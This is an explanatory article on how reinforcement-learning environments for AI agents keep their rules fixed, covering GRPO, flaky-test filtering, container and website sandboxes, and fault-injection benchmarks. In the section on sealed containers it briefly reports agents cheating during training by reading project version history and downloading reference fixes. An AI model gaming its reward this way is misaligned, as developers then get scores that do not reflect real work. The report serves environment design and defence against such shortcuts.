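# Stationarity Assumptions in Reinforcement-Learning Environments for AI Agents

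## What a stationary training environment is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that scores the outcome, called the reward, and training then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers now use this method to train AI agents, which are large language models that call software tools as well as write text. An agent may search a database, edit code, run a command or fill in a web form. An *environment* is the software in which the agent acts during training, including the tools, the starting state, the task and the check that assigns the reward.

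An environment is *stationary* when the rules by which it responds to actions and assigns reward do not change over time. Environments for training agents are usually stationary. Their tools also usually work, and every task has a solution that a program can recognise, though stationarity requires neither. None of this is guaranteed once an agent is in use. Services go down, companies rename the fields of their interfaces, and customers ask for impossible things. Whether practice under fixed rules prepares an agent for such conditions depends a good deal on exactly what stays fixed.

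### One episode of training

Suppose a developer wants an agent that handles changes to airline bookings. The environment holds a small database of flights, customers, bookings and payments. The task is a message from a customer who wants to move to tomorrow's first flight and pay the difference with a saved card. The agent's first observation is that message and a list of available tools. It replies with a tool call, such as a search for tomorrow's flights. The tool queries the database and returns three flights, which become the next observation. The agent then calls one tool to write the new flight into the booking and another to record the charge.

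An attempt, called a *rollout*, ends when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A *verifier* (the program or model that checks a finished rollout) then compares the database with what it should contain: the right flight, one charge of the right amount, and no other changes. The reward is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. Afterward, the training software replaces the altered database with the original copy, and the agent starts again from the same message and the same three flights.

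Real training environments have the same parts. *Agent World Model* (2026) automatically generates environments in which an SQLite database holds the state, Python tools read and write it, and generated code verifies the result. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents in coding environments where the state includes the files of a software project. The agent can take at most 50 actions by default, and the reward is 1 if its final patch passes tests withheld from the agent and 0 otherwise.

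### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of an agent that acts on observations because it cannot see the full state. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. A state includes everything that is true of the environment, whether or not the agent can see it.
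- A is the set of actions, here mostly tool calls.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function: the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward function. In the airline example it is zero until the verifier runs.
- Ω is the set of observations, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of receiving observation o.
- γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, discounts rewards that arrive later.

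The agent chooses each action from its history of observations and earlier actions. The state hidden from it may matter a great deal. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests tool-using agents under faulty conditions, includes in this hidden state the user's real intent, the actual implementation of every tool and the "runtime health" of every service. An agent that receives an error message has to infer from it whether the server is down.

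Stationarity is a condition on P and R. Give each a time index, and the environment is stationary if

P_t(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) and R_t(s, a) = R(s, a) for every time t.

The state may change at every step, as the database does whenever the agent writes to it. Only the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action must stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) lists this as a numbered assumption of the standard theory, and *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it fundamental to classic decision processes. Work on AI agents tends to leave the assumption unstated. Li, Jin and colleagues classify environments by eight pairs of attributes, including deterministic versus nondeterministic, but none of the pairs covers whether the rules change over time.

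Adding time to the state turns a non-stationary process into a stationary one, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) point out in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If the flight search goes down at 14:00 in every rollout, the outage is a fact about states in which the clock reads 14:00, and an agent that goes through the same afternoon a thousand times will learn it. Adding time is harmless when the agent can replay the same process, but it stops helping when each experience is unique, as with most real outages, because the agent can't explore the future in advance. Whether the process is formally stationary therefore matters less than whether training repeats the relevant change often enough for the agent to learn from it.

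### A tool that fails one time in ten

Random failures do not by themselves make an environment non-stationary. Suppose the flight search returns an error on 10% of calls, independently of what happened before, and the state includes the tool's latest output. The same action in the same state can then have two results, so the tool is not deterministic. But the probability of an error stays at 0.1 throughout every rollout and all of training, so P does not depend on time and the environment is stationary.

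An agent can learn that failure rate, or at least learn to retry when a call fails. Two calls in a row fail with probability 0.01 and three with probability 0.001, so retrying nearly always works and training rewards it.

Now put the agent to work at an airline where, on one task in a hundred, the search is down for longer than the task lasts. Three errors arrive in a row. An outage produces three errors with certainty and a healthy tool produces them once in a thousand times, so by Bayes' rule the probability of an outage is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%. The sensible thing is to stop and tell the customer. In the training environment, however, the share of outages was zero, and the same calculation with zero in place of 0.01 gives zero after any number of errors. The agent has learned the rate and nothing about the rate changing. (A language model has read about outages before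 this training begins, so it may still stop. The reward did nothing to encourage it.)

A developer could fix this while keeping the environment stationary by starting one rollout in a hundred with a broken search tool. Whether the tool works would then be part of the hidden state, and the proportion of rollouts with a broken tool would stay fixed. But no sequence of calls could complete the booking in those rollouts, so the verifier would have to reward stopping. That conflicts with two other properties of ordinary training environments, neither of which is related to time.

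### Five properties that travel together

Researchers have several terms for the tidiness of training and test environments. The terms differ slightly in meaning and together cover at least five properties. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a study of how trained agents cope with altered tools, use "static world assumption" to mean that tools, their formats and the logic of interaction come from the same distribution in training and in use. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, describe a "clean interface" with stable rules, reliable tools and a single explicit objective. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, use "idealized assumptions" to refer to carefully written instructions and stable environments.

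| Property | What it means | How it fails at the airline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic tools | The same call in the same state always gives the same result | The search returns an error on one call in ten |
| Fixed rules within an episode | P and R stay the same from the first step to the last | The search starts to fail on half of all calls midway through a task |
| Same conditions in training and use | Later requests, tools and faults come from the distribution the agent trained on | The airline renames a field of the search tool after training ends |
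| Guaranteed solvability | Some sequence of actions earns the full reward | Tomorrow's first flight is full |
| A goal that a program can check | Code can tell success from failure | The customer wants "whichever flight will tire my mother least" |

Stationarity means only that the environment's rules stay fixed within an episode and from one rollout to the next. Any of the other conditions can fail even when the environment is stationary. After the airline renames its field, for instance, the new system may be as stationary as the old one, but the agent is still unprepared for it.

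The grid game that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built to test language models shows the difference between random tools and changing rules. Each game has a fixed base chance, drawn between 0 and 10%, that a move fails, which is the same kind of noise as the airline's faulty search. The environment also switches mode every 25 steps, which can alter how reliable moves are. Every 100 steps the player's abilities drift, so moves may slip more often and sensing may cost more. A player could cope well with the constant failure chance and still miss the drift. The games remain solvable throughout, so solvability does not depend on fixed rules either.

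The proposed remedies relax different properties. Chen and colleagues make tools non-deterministic by adding noise during training. They replace some tool results with errors, truncated output or misleading information, which also brings training closer to the conditions of use. They deliberately keep every task solvable, and a trained model still scores the outcome. They increase the frequency of the noise from one stage of training to the next, as the agent adapts, but not within a rollout. Some of their simulated users change their minds during a conversation, which is the nearest the method comes to changing rules within an episode, though the underlying task stays the same.

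Altering the training data relaxes the assumption that conditions in use will match those in training. Zhou and colleagues train on requests with typing errors, tool lists with confusing duplicates and tools with misleading descriptions, so that the agent meets fewer unfamiliar conditions in use. They deliberately leave out runtime errors, so the training doesn't cover tools that fail or rules that change. Environments that adapt to the agent let the distribution of tasks change during training. In the most common form, as Li, Jin and colleagues describe it, tasks get harder as the agent improves, but their description doesn't require any rule to change during a rollout. All three approaches largely keep the rules fixed within an episode, whereas a sudden outage changes them partway through.

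### Why developers keep environments stable

Much of the reason lies in how training turns rewards into changes to the model. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out for mathematical problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

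Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the actions of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Take four attempts at the airline task, of which only the first succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √3/4, or about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The other cases follow in the same way:

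| Successes out of four | μ | σ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all four rollouts get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards also sets the size of the training update, which is therefore largest when the group is evenly split. They give the probability that all rollouts get the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, for a task with success rate p and a group of G rollouts. With p = 0.25 and G = 4, that is about 32%. An unsolvable task always produces such a group,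 so developers have one reason to remove tasks of this kind.

Comparing rollouts within a group makes sense only if they faced the same conditions. Suppose two of the four rollouts make identical calls, but the flight search fails during one of them. The failed rollout earns 0 and the other earns 1, so GRPO both discourages and encourages the same behaviour. The advantage also applies to every action in a rollout, so sound early steps lose credit along with the step that hit the error. If such accidents are random, they average out, but learning then takes many more rollouts than it would with reproducible rewards.

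Li, Wang and colleagues rely even more on reproducibility. They rewind a coding rollout to an earlier step, have the agent try a different action there, and credit the original action with the difference between the two final rewards. They assume deterministic transitions outright and list random continuations and imperfect replay as limitations of the method.

The number of rollouts also matters. Chen and colleagues train with a batch size of 32 and 64 rollouts per task, or 2,048 rollouts per batch. A live booking system would have to accept and then undo all of their changes, and the first rollout to take the last seat would spoil the task for the rest. Private copies of a small database avoid this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives a similar reason for training on a travel-planning benchmark with a local sandbox: many rollouts can run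 at once at no charge, whereas tasks on the open web carry "prohibitive API costs", the fees for calling commercial services.

Stable conditions also allow fair comparison between training methods. Li, Wang and colleagues gave their method and ordinary GRPO the same training time on the same hardware. The agent trained with their method solved 41.7% of the issues in a standard coding benchmark, and the one trained with GRPO solved 36.7%. If a breakdown had spoiled a tenth of the tasks during the first agent's test, its score would have fallen by about four points, hiding most of the five-point difference. Lv and colleagues were studying change, but they also chose a synthetic sandbox for this reason, because temporary faults in real services would have made the effects of their deliberate changes harder to measure.

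Li, Jin and colleagues also cite safety and privacy as reasons not to practise on real systems, and describe real-world environments as "inherently irreproducible", which makes mistakes there exceptionally damaging. One alternative is to have a language model simulate the environment, so that nothing has to be built. According to *ToolVerse* (2026), such simulations often suffer from invented facts, inconsistency and poor tracking of what has already changed. A simulated airline that loses a booking between two calls can't be used to score an agent, which is one reason to hold the state in code and a database.

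## How coding environments filter out unstable tasks

A coding agent works on a whole software project, so its environment has to hold more than the airline's small database. It includes the project's files, an operating system, a particular version of the programming language, and often dozens of third-party libraries. Any of these can make the same command produce different results on different runs. Some developers therefore test coding tasks for stability before training an agent on them, and discard those that fail.

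### From a pull request to a training task

Many of these tasks begin as a pull request, a change that someone proposed to a software project. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such task, number 814 from the Python project sepal_ui, through its training system. The raw record contains a snapshot of the project, the issue (a written report of the problem) and the *reference patch*, the code change that solved it. It also contains a second patch that adds tests, and two lists of tests: those that must start passing and those that must keep passing.

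Du and colleagues drew number 814 from a pool based on OpenSWE, a collection that Fu, Wu and colleagues present in *daVinci-Env* (2026). Fu and colleagues built the collection by running about 572,000 pull requests through an automated pipeline. For each pull request, an AI agent writes instructions for building a *container image*, a frozen copy of an operating system with the project and its libraries installed. Any number of identical, isolated containers can start from that image. In a pilot, builds often timed out while downloading Python or a library. Fu and colleagues therefore removed sources of network failure before there was a task to train on, by preparing images with Python already installed and copying each project from a local store instead of fetching it from GitHub, which hosts the projects.

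The pipeline then checks that the tests fail without the reference patch and pass with it. Developers keep tasks that meet both conditions because they have seen a working solution, which makes these tasks *solvable by construction*. Another agent reads the logs to catch false successes and mark hopeless cases, such as those with conflicting libraries. The pipeline produced 45,320 environments, about 8% of the pull requests.

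In the LEGO-RL system, the container for number 814 gets one processor core and 4 GB of memory, and the agent has 50 minutes. The agent sees only the project as it was before the repair. The system adds the tests and the reference patch to the container after the agent has finished.

Du and colleagues kept only 2,699 of 36,884 candidate tasks. Rules on validity, variety and complexity reduced the pool to 22,806, and building each task and checking its verifier reduced it to 21,681. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading script itself applied the reference patch, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work. Finally, a model attempted each remaining task four times, and they kept the tasks it solved one to three times, because a group of attempts with identical scores provides no training signal.

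### Three runs of a known solution

One successful run with the reference patch shows that a solution exists, but not that the tests will produce the same results next time. A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code. Li and colleagues' counterfactual method rewinds a coding rollout and compares two endings, so a flaky result would look like the effect of an action. To exclude flaky tests, they run each task's reference patch three times in separate containers, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order. They admit the task only if the same tests pass and fail all three times.

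The candidate tasks came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, two public collections of tasks from real projects. The filter discarded 6.8% of the SWE-Gym tasks (166 of 2,438) and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench tasks, leaving 3,472 for training. Most of the 166 discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order in which Python lists the members of a set, on randomised hashes (numbers that Python computes to look up data), or on implicit time-zone conversions.

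Li and colleagues name three sources of variation. All three are routine in software work, and engineers learn something from having to deal with each.

| Source | How the training system removes it | What a working engineer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests that depend on the time, the order of the tests or a random seed | Three reruns with new seeds and shuffled order | To repeat a failed test before rewriting the code, and to suspect the test as well as the change |
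| Tests that depend on the network, such as package indexes and outside services | A frozen copy of the package server, and recorded web responses | To pin versions, check whether a service is down, and tell one's own mistake from someone else's new release |
| Races between file operations, and the order in which the system runs parallel threads | Three reruns, though some variation survives | To hunt for a fault that appears in one run out of fifty, and not to treat one passing run as proof |

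The network matters most as a source of outages, and rerunning a task is a poor way to guard against them. Three runs on the same afternoon would all use the same version of a library and miss the new version that comes out next month. Li and colleagues therefore send all package downloads to a *mirror*, a private copy of the package server, which fixes every package's version, contents and description when they admit the task. An agent that installs a library then gets the same files in every rollout, even if the library's developers have since changed it.

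A small minority of tasks have tests that send requests to other websites. For these, Li and colleagues record every request and response while the reference solution runs, then replay the responses during training. The software matches a request by its type, its address and a fingerprint of its contents. If a request has no match, the software reports an error and they exclude the task. The recorded service can't go down or change its answers. Replay also favours solutions that resemble the reference, because a correct patch that sent a different request would have no matching recording.

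Three reruns remove badly unstable tests more reliably than slightly unstable ones. Suppose a task has one flaky test, which fails with probability q on each run. The three results agree, and the filter admits the task, with probability (1 − q)³ + q³. This is 25% for a test that fails half the time, but 73% for one that fails one time in ten. The 6.8% and 9.4% figures therefore probably underestimate how many tasks were unstable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some variation remains, for example in tests that depend on the order in which the file system lists files.

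Flaky tests would be especially harmful if developers selected tasks by difficulty without first checking stability. If an agent always writes a correct patch but the test passes it only half the time, the agent has a 7/8 chance of succeeding in one to three of four attempts. Developers looking for moderately difficult tasks would then select this one, and training would reward the agent for random test results.

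Li and colleagues tested how much instability training could tolerate by giving some replayed steps an output drawn from recorded reruns. With no added noise, their agent solved 36.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of 500 software issues. It solved 35.6% with noise on 5% of replayed steps and 34.8% with noise on 10%. Ordinary GRPO with the same amount of computing reached 33.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the method still appears to work with a modest amount of random variation.

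An outage would be worse than this noise because it would push every result in the same direction. If the original rollout succeeds and the package server then goes down, the alternatives that need the server all fail, and the method gives the original actions full credit whether or not they were good. Li and colleagues warn that averaging more replays can't remove this kind of systematic shift. Their reason for excluding outages is sound, but it applies only to methods that compare two runs made at different times.

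### Sealed containers and benchmark checks

Du and colleagues also restrict the network, partly to prevent cheating. Before they added defences, they found agents reading the project's version history, which can contain the answer, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. Agents also downloaded the reference fix, at a rate of 1.9%. LEGO-RL now hides the history during the attempt and controls network access through a separate process that the agent can't modify. The network restrictions also keep agents from encountering the ordinary problem of a website that responds slowly or not at all.

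The same system packs everything needed for grading into the container image, so a verdict never depends on an outside server. In 50 paired runs, verification took a median of 3.8 seconds with the packed tools and 2.7 seconds without them. Du and colleagues accept the delay because packing the tools makes the reward reproducible.

By contrast, the admission check in *daVinci-Env* mainly tests whether the verifier works. It runs the tests once without the repair and once with it, which catches tests that can't detect the bug. But a test that randomly fails one time in ten would still pass the second run 90% of the time. A task that passes the check also may not work elsewhere. Fu and colleagues cut SWE-rebench from about 21,300 tasks to 18,800 because some reference patches no longer ran successfully on their machines.

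Benchmark designers apply similar checks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, an evaluation set of 1,865 problems from 41 projects, using containers prepared by professional engineers. They ran the tests for each reference solution several times and dropped any problem whose tests didn't pass consistently. Human reviewers then removed irrelevant or overly broad tests from those that an agent's patch has to turn from failing to passing. Such checks keep comparisons between models fair, but they also mean that an agent can be both trained and tested under stable conditions, so a high score won't show whether it handles unstable software badly.

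### When the sandbox crashes

Filtering tasks in advance can't stop a container from failing to start or timing out during training. When this happens, the training software can retry the rollout, score it zero, or *mask* it so that it doesn't affect the update.

LEGO-RL masks rollouts that end in infrastructure failure. In a group of eight attempts, for example, four might succeed, three fail and one crash. If the crash scored zero, the group would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the crashed attempt would get an advantage of −1, which would penalize even its sound steps. Masking leaves seven attempts with a mean of 4/7. The successes then get advantages of about +0.87, the failures get about −1.15, and the crashed attempt has no effect.

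The proportion of masked rollouts depended on the *harness*, the program that connects a language model to its tools and manages the conversation. Du and colleagues masked 7.1% of rollouts with Claude Code, 6.4% with OpenCode and 2.4% with the OpenHands SDK. The main cause was timeouts with Claude Code and environment setup failures with OpenCode.

LEGO-RL keeps the score of an attempt that reaches the limit on turns or text, but masks one that exceeds the 50-minute time limit. This has an odd effect when a tool stops responding. An agent that keeps calling the tool until its turns run out scores zero and learns to avoid this, while an agent that waits on a single frozen command until time runs out learns nothing, because its rollout is excluded. An agent that stops to report the problem also scores zero, since the verifier only checks the tests.

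During validation, when developers measure progress without updating the model, LEGO-RL scores attempts lost to harness failures as zero and doesn't retry them, which can distort the results. In four experiments that began with the same model, the initial scores differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. Counting only the tasks that ran reduced the difference to 0.8 points. In a separate run, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because the task setup was broken, not because the model had gotten worse. According to the logs, only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier.

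Retrying would have made those scores more reliable, and Li and colleagues count retries as part of training time, but it would not have taught an agent to cope with a crash. A retry replaces the failed attempt, masking excludes it from training, and a score of zero penalizes a careful response as much as a careless one. LEGO-RL is a single system, and other developers may handle crashes differently, but under any of these arrangements an agent could learn to cope with a crash only if its response were rewarded.

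Ordinary errors, such as a command that fails because of a wrong file name, stay in the training rollouts, but Du and colleagues still saw more improvement in checking than in recovery. During the OpenHands run, the share of rollouts in which the agent reread a file after editing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Among rollouts with a failed command, the share that still solved the task rose only from 63.9% to 66.8%. On the 500 validation tasks, attempts that used up their budget repeating themselves without progress increased from 1.6% to 5.4% (8 tasks to 27). These figures come from one run, and the last comes from a rule that looks for repetition. But they fit with a reward that comes only at the end and doesn't distinguish a good recovery from a good first attempt.

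Error handling can also disappear from training data in *supervised fine-tuning*, where a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. Fu and colleagues masked mistaken steps that led to an error message. This removes less than dropping the whole attempt, because the error message stays in the model's input and the model can still learn from the recovery that follows.

### Tasks that begin with a broken environment

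Some developers deliberately include faulty environments in training material and make the fault the task. *CLI-Gym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a container in which every test passes and has an agent sabotage it. In one example, the agent overwrote parts of two system libraries in a container for pandas, a Python library for data analysis, which caused some imports and basic Linux commands to fail. The system saves the damage as build commands so that it can recreate the fault exactly. A language model then writes an issue based on the failed tests, and another agent has to make those tests pass again.

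This produced 1,655 tasks from 29 projects. Lin and colleagues collected 417 successful repairs and removed those that were too short or had used shortcuts, which left 291. Fine-tuning on these alone raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, from 10.3% to 32.4% on Terminal-Bench 1.0, a set of 80 command-line tasks. Fine-tuning on about 48,000 ordinary coding attempts raised it only to 22.1%, and combining the two raised it to 38.9%. In a separate test with 100 repairs, performance improved as the repairs came from more projects, which suggests that variety in the faults matters.

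Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKSMITH*, go further and treat building a working container as a separate skill. Their model, DockSmith, reads a project's files, writes build instructions, and uses the error logs to revise them. Fine-tuning raised its success rate from 19.5% to 39.7% on Multi-Docker-Eval, a benchmark for container building. The best other model they compared reached 37.7%. Adding container-building attempts to ordinary coding data also improved results on other benchmarks, by up to 3.37 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the mix.

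Together these results are good evidence that agents can learn to diagnose faulty dependencies and that the skill transfers to other work. But both projects fine-tuned only on successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues also removed very long or repetitive attempts, and they generated their data with a controller that forces a change of strategy when the same agents keep trying without progress. The model therefore gets plenty of practice at making successful repairs but very little at deciding that a repair won't work. The faults in Lin and colleagues' environments are also present from the start and don't change until the agent fixes them, so the environments remain stationary.

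The issue text also makes a large difference. In the pandas example, the agent knows from the first message that something is broken and that its job is to fix it. The tests then confirm whether it succeeded. Lin and colleagues vary how much guidance the text gives, and can leave out a hint, but even the vaguest version contains a report of a fault.

An agent faces a different problem if it is asked to correct how pandas reads dates in the same damaged container. It may first see an import error just after it has edited a file. It then has to find out whether the edit caused the error, perhaps by undoing the edit and running the import again. In a filtered training task, the agent's own edit is nearly always the cause, because developers have removed most tasks in which errors have other causes. If the agent traces the error to a system library, it also has to decide whether to repair something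 the user never mentioned or to report it first.

The agent can at least repair that fault from inside the container. Suppose instead that the fix requires a library the agent doesn't have, and the package server goes down for the day. The agent can look for a copy elsewhere, finish what doesn't depend on the library, or stop and explain what is missing. If no copy exists, it can't make the tests pass. The admission check in *daVinci-Env* would reject a task built around such an outage, because the reference patch would fail too.

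## How web and desktop environments reset the world after every attempt

A coding agent changes files inside its own container, so a developer can undo a whole attempt by deleting the container. But when a web agent books a room on a real website, it changes a database on someone else's server, which the developer can't reset. Many developers therefore train agents on restorable copies of websites and computers.

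### Copies of websites and snapshots of machines

A self-hosted website has its own server, pages and database of invented or imported users, products and messages. The agent clicks and types in a browser as a visitor would. As with the airline's database, the training software checks the result after each rollout and restores the original copy, so every attempt starts with the same layout, content and user accounts.

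A *virtual machine* extends the idea to a whole computer by simulating one in software, with its disk and memory kept as files on a real computer. A *snapshot* saves those files at a chosen moment, perhaps with a spreadsheet open and one unread email. Restoring it brings back the documents, settings and open windows. To check the result, a verifier might read one cell of the spreadsheet the agent saved.

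Neither method freezes everything automatically. A restored machine often takes the current time from its host, so "next Friday" means a different date each week unless the developer also fixes the clock. A snapshot also covers only the machine itself, so restoring it won't unsend a real email the agent sent. A fully repeatable task needs a local copy of every outside service it uses.

Later work is modeled on WebArena (2023) and OSWorld (2024). WebArena runs a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a map and an encyclopedia in containers. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) describes OSWorld as a desktop where agents can use arbitrary applications. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on WebArena-Verified, a checked and revised version of WebArena. People built the early environments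 by hand, but several newer projects have AI agents build theirs.

### How Echoverse builds its worlds

*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) describes twelve environments that Microsoft Research built in this way. Ten imitate whole applications, including email, banking, health records and a lodging marketplace. The other two each drill a single kind of control, date pickers in one and search filters in the other. The paper uses *world* to mean an application together with its tasks and verifier.

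Design starts with the workflows to be taught and works backwards to the application. If one workflow is booking a room for three guests, the site needs a search page, availability dates, a guest counter and a payment step, and the database needs somewhere to store each choice. AI agents turn such scenarios into a specification and then into a list of claims that software can check. Other agents write the application, test the claims by operating the interface and reading the database, and repair whatever fails. A world moves on to the next stage when at least 95% of its claims hold and no serious fault remains. The lodging marketplace, EchoStay, has 23 database tables and about 3,700 listings taken from public rental data.

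The agents then write tasks about people and objects that exist in the database. A checking agent confirms that each task is possible by reading the application's source code, querying the data and operating the interface. This check ensures that the tasks are solvable, as a reference patch does for the coding tasks.

Pandya and colleagues call a world *deep* if it supports every workflow its tasks require and each workflow leaves an effect that a verifier can check. They trained a small model on either shallow or deep imitations of two real websites, then tested it on the real sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the untrained model solved 80% of tasks, the model trained in the shallow world solved 75%, and the model trained in the deep world solved 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the figures were 48%, 48% and 65%. A convincing-looking copy can evidently be poor practice,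 though the size of the benefit from depth is uncertain because there were only a few dozen tasks per site.

The verifier compares the database before and after the rollout. If the task was to book a room, the right booking must appear among the changes. If the task was to find a figure, the agent's answer must match one read from the database, within some tolerance, so $288 is acceptable for $287.62. A language model makes the final comparison, but it is given only the outcome and the reference, so an agent can't pass by claiming success. The verifier also ignores additional changes, such as starring an email while marking it read. Ignoring a star is reasonable, but the same rule could pass an agent that made the right booking and cancelled another.

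Echoverse includes much of what makes real applications difficult. Permissions and error messages follow the application's logic, messages reach their recipients, and early choices limit later ones. But the date never advances, and the starting data never change. Each application is also self-contained, so no outside service can time out or block the agent. Pandya and colleagues fixed slow pages and other interface faults that got in the way. In the forum world, this raised the number of tasks solved in one set of 37 from 0 to 36. The fixes were sensible, but agents will encounter slow pages elsewhere.

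These worlds work well for training. Imitating successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much larger model, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score from 36.5% to 67.1%. Reinforcement learning in five of the worlds then raised its score on 125 separate tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The reward in this stage depends on the worlds being reliable. It includes a check of the final result, with a penalty for a wrong outcome. A model also scores each step 1 if it had a useful effect and 0 if it produced an error, repeated an earlier action or did nothing. An error in a working application usually reflects a mistake by the agent, but during an outage the same reward would give 0 to a correct request and penalize an agent for stopping to report the problem.

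### Practising on live sites

In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the live web, with 292,092 tasks across 127,645 websites. A shop's home page may show different products on each visit, so the same clicks can have different results. Training still raised the agent's success rate on unfamiliar sites from 26.2% to 42.9%, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't strictly need a stationary environment. The training method probably helped, because it reinforces successful rollouts and ignores failed ones. If a page fails to load, a training example is lost, but the actions that came before it aren't penalized.

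Bai and colleagues can't inspect the websites' databases, and most of their tasks have no reference answer. So GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes a list of criteria for each task, picks out the informative screenshots and checks each criterion. The agent earns the reward only if it meets all of them. One task was to list the foods a diet excludes and explain why each is excluded. The agent listed the foods but gave only general reasons. A judge that saw only the task description accepted this answer, but the judge with the criteria and a human reviewer both rejected it. The criteria are sometimes too strict, which denies reward to some successful rollouts but makes false rewards less likely.

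Blocked pages are a bigger problem. Some websites refuse frequent requests from the same server, and the share of blocked attempts rose as training went on, so the training traffic was changing the environment. Bai and colleagues use GPT-4o to detect blocked sites and add them to a list that later training avoids. They also instruct the agent to leave any page with a CAPTCHA, a test that screens out automated visitors, and continue on another relevant site. Switching sites works for a general question, but not when the user's booking is on the blocked site.

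Login walls come up less often because developers choose tasks that avoid them. Pandya and colleagues point out that a public benchmark can't include real passwords, so live-web benchmarks consist almost entirely of tasks on pages that anyone can open. WebGym draws many of its tasks from such benchmarks. A dead link would have little effect on training, because if a task needs a page that no longer exists, no rollout succeeds and the agent learns nothing from it, including how to report that the page is gone.

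Two other choices in WebGym favour speed over patience. Bai and colleagues remove any step that leaves the screen unchanged, even from a successful rollout. If a page takes three tries to load, the agent gets credit only for the third. They also cut the maximum number of steps by a third, which raised the best success rate from 38.2% to 42.9%. They suggest the tighter limit helps by discouraging rollouts that succeed only after a long search. However, it also leaves the agent fewer steps to recover from a fault.

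Recording a website is a compromise between building a copy and using the live web. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) records a real website's traffic and replays it offline, as some coding environments do for tests that need the web. When matching a request to the recording, it ignores timestamps and session tokens (temporary codes that identify a visit) because they differ every time. It keeps only sessions in which an agent can complete the task from the recording, which leaves about 15,600 environments. Recordings preserve the look of real sites but work poorly for tasks that change saved data, so *Weblica* also trains agents on websites written by AI.

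| Condition | Private application | Recorded site | Live site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout and content | Fixed | Fixed when recorded | Change between visits |
| Saved data | The agent changes a copy, which the software then restores | Hard to reproduce | The developer can't undo changes |
| Network | Local | Disconnected | Timeouts, blocks and CAPTCHAs |
| Basis of the reward | Database contents | A model's reading of screenshots | A model's reading of screenshots |

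### What agents lose when conditions vary

Pandya and colleagues directly measured how much blocking lowers an agent's scores by testing their fine-tuned model on live websites, both over an ordinary data-centre connection and through a service that avoids bot blocks and rate limits. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on popular sites, the model scored 55.6% over the ordinary connection and 71.5% through the service. Fine-tuning had improved the score by only about five points under either condition. On a second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the gap between connections was about six points.

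More training attempts in the same worlds helped little. Raising the number from 6,400 to 20,000 increased the WebVoyager score only from 54.8% to 55.6%, while the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding worlds kept improving the WebVoyager score, so the variety of worlds appears to matter more than the number of attempts.

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) added faults to existing benchmarks without changing the websites. They placed a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy can delay a page and replace it with a network error, return the server error code 500, or hold back the scripts that make buttons work. They tested three GPT-4o agents on 660 WebArena tasks, 112 tasks from REAL (a set of replicas of popular websites) and 643 from WebVoyager. In a further test, they told the agents to refresh the page after a temporary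 error.

| Tasks solved | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
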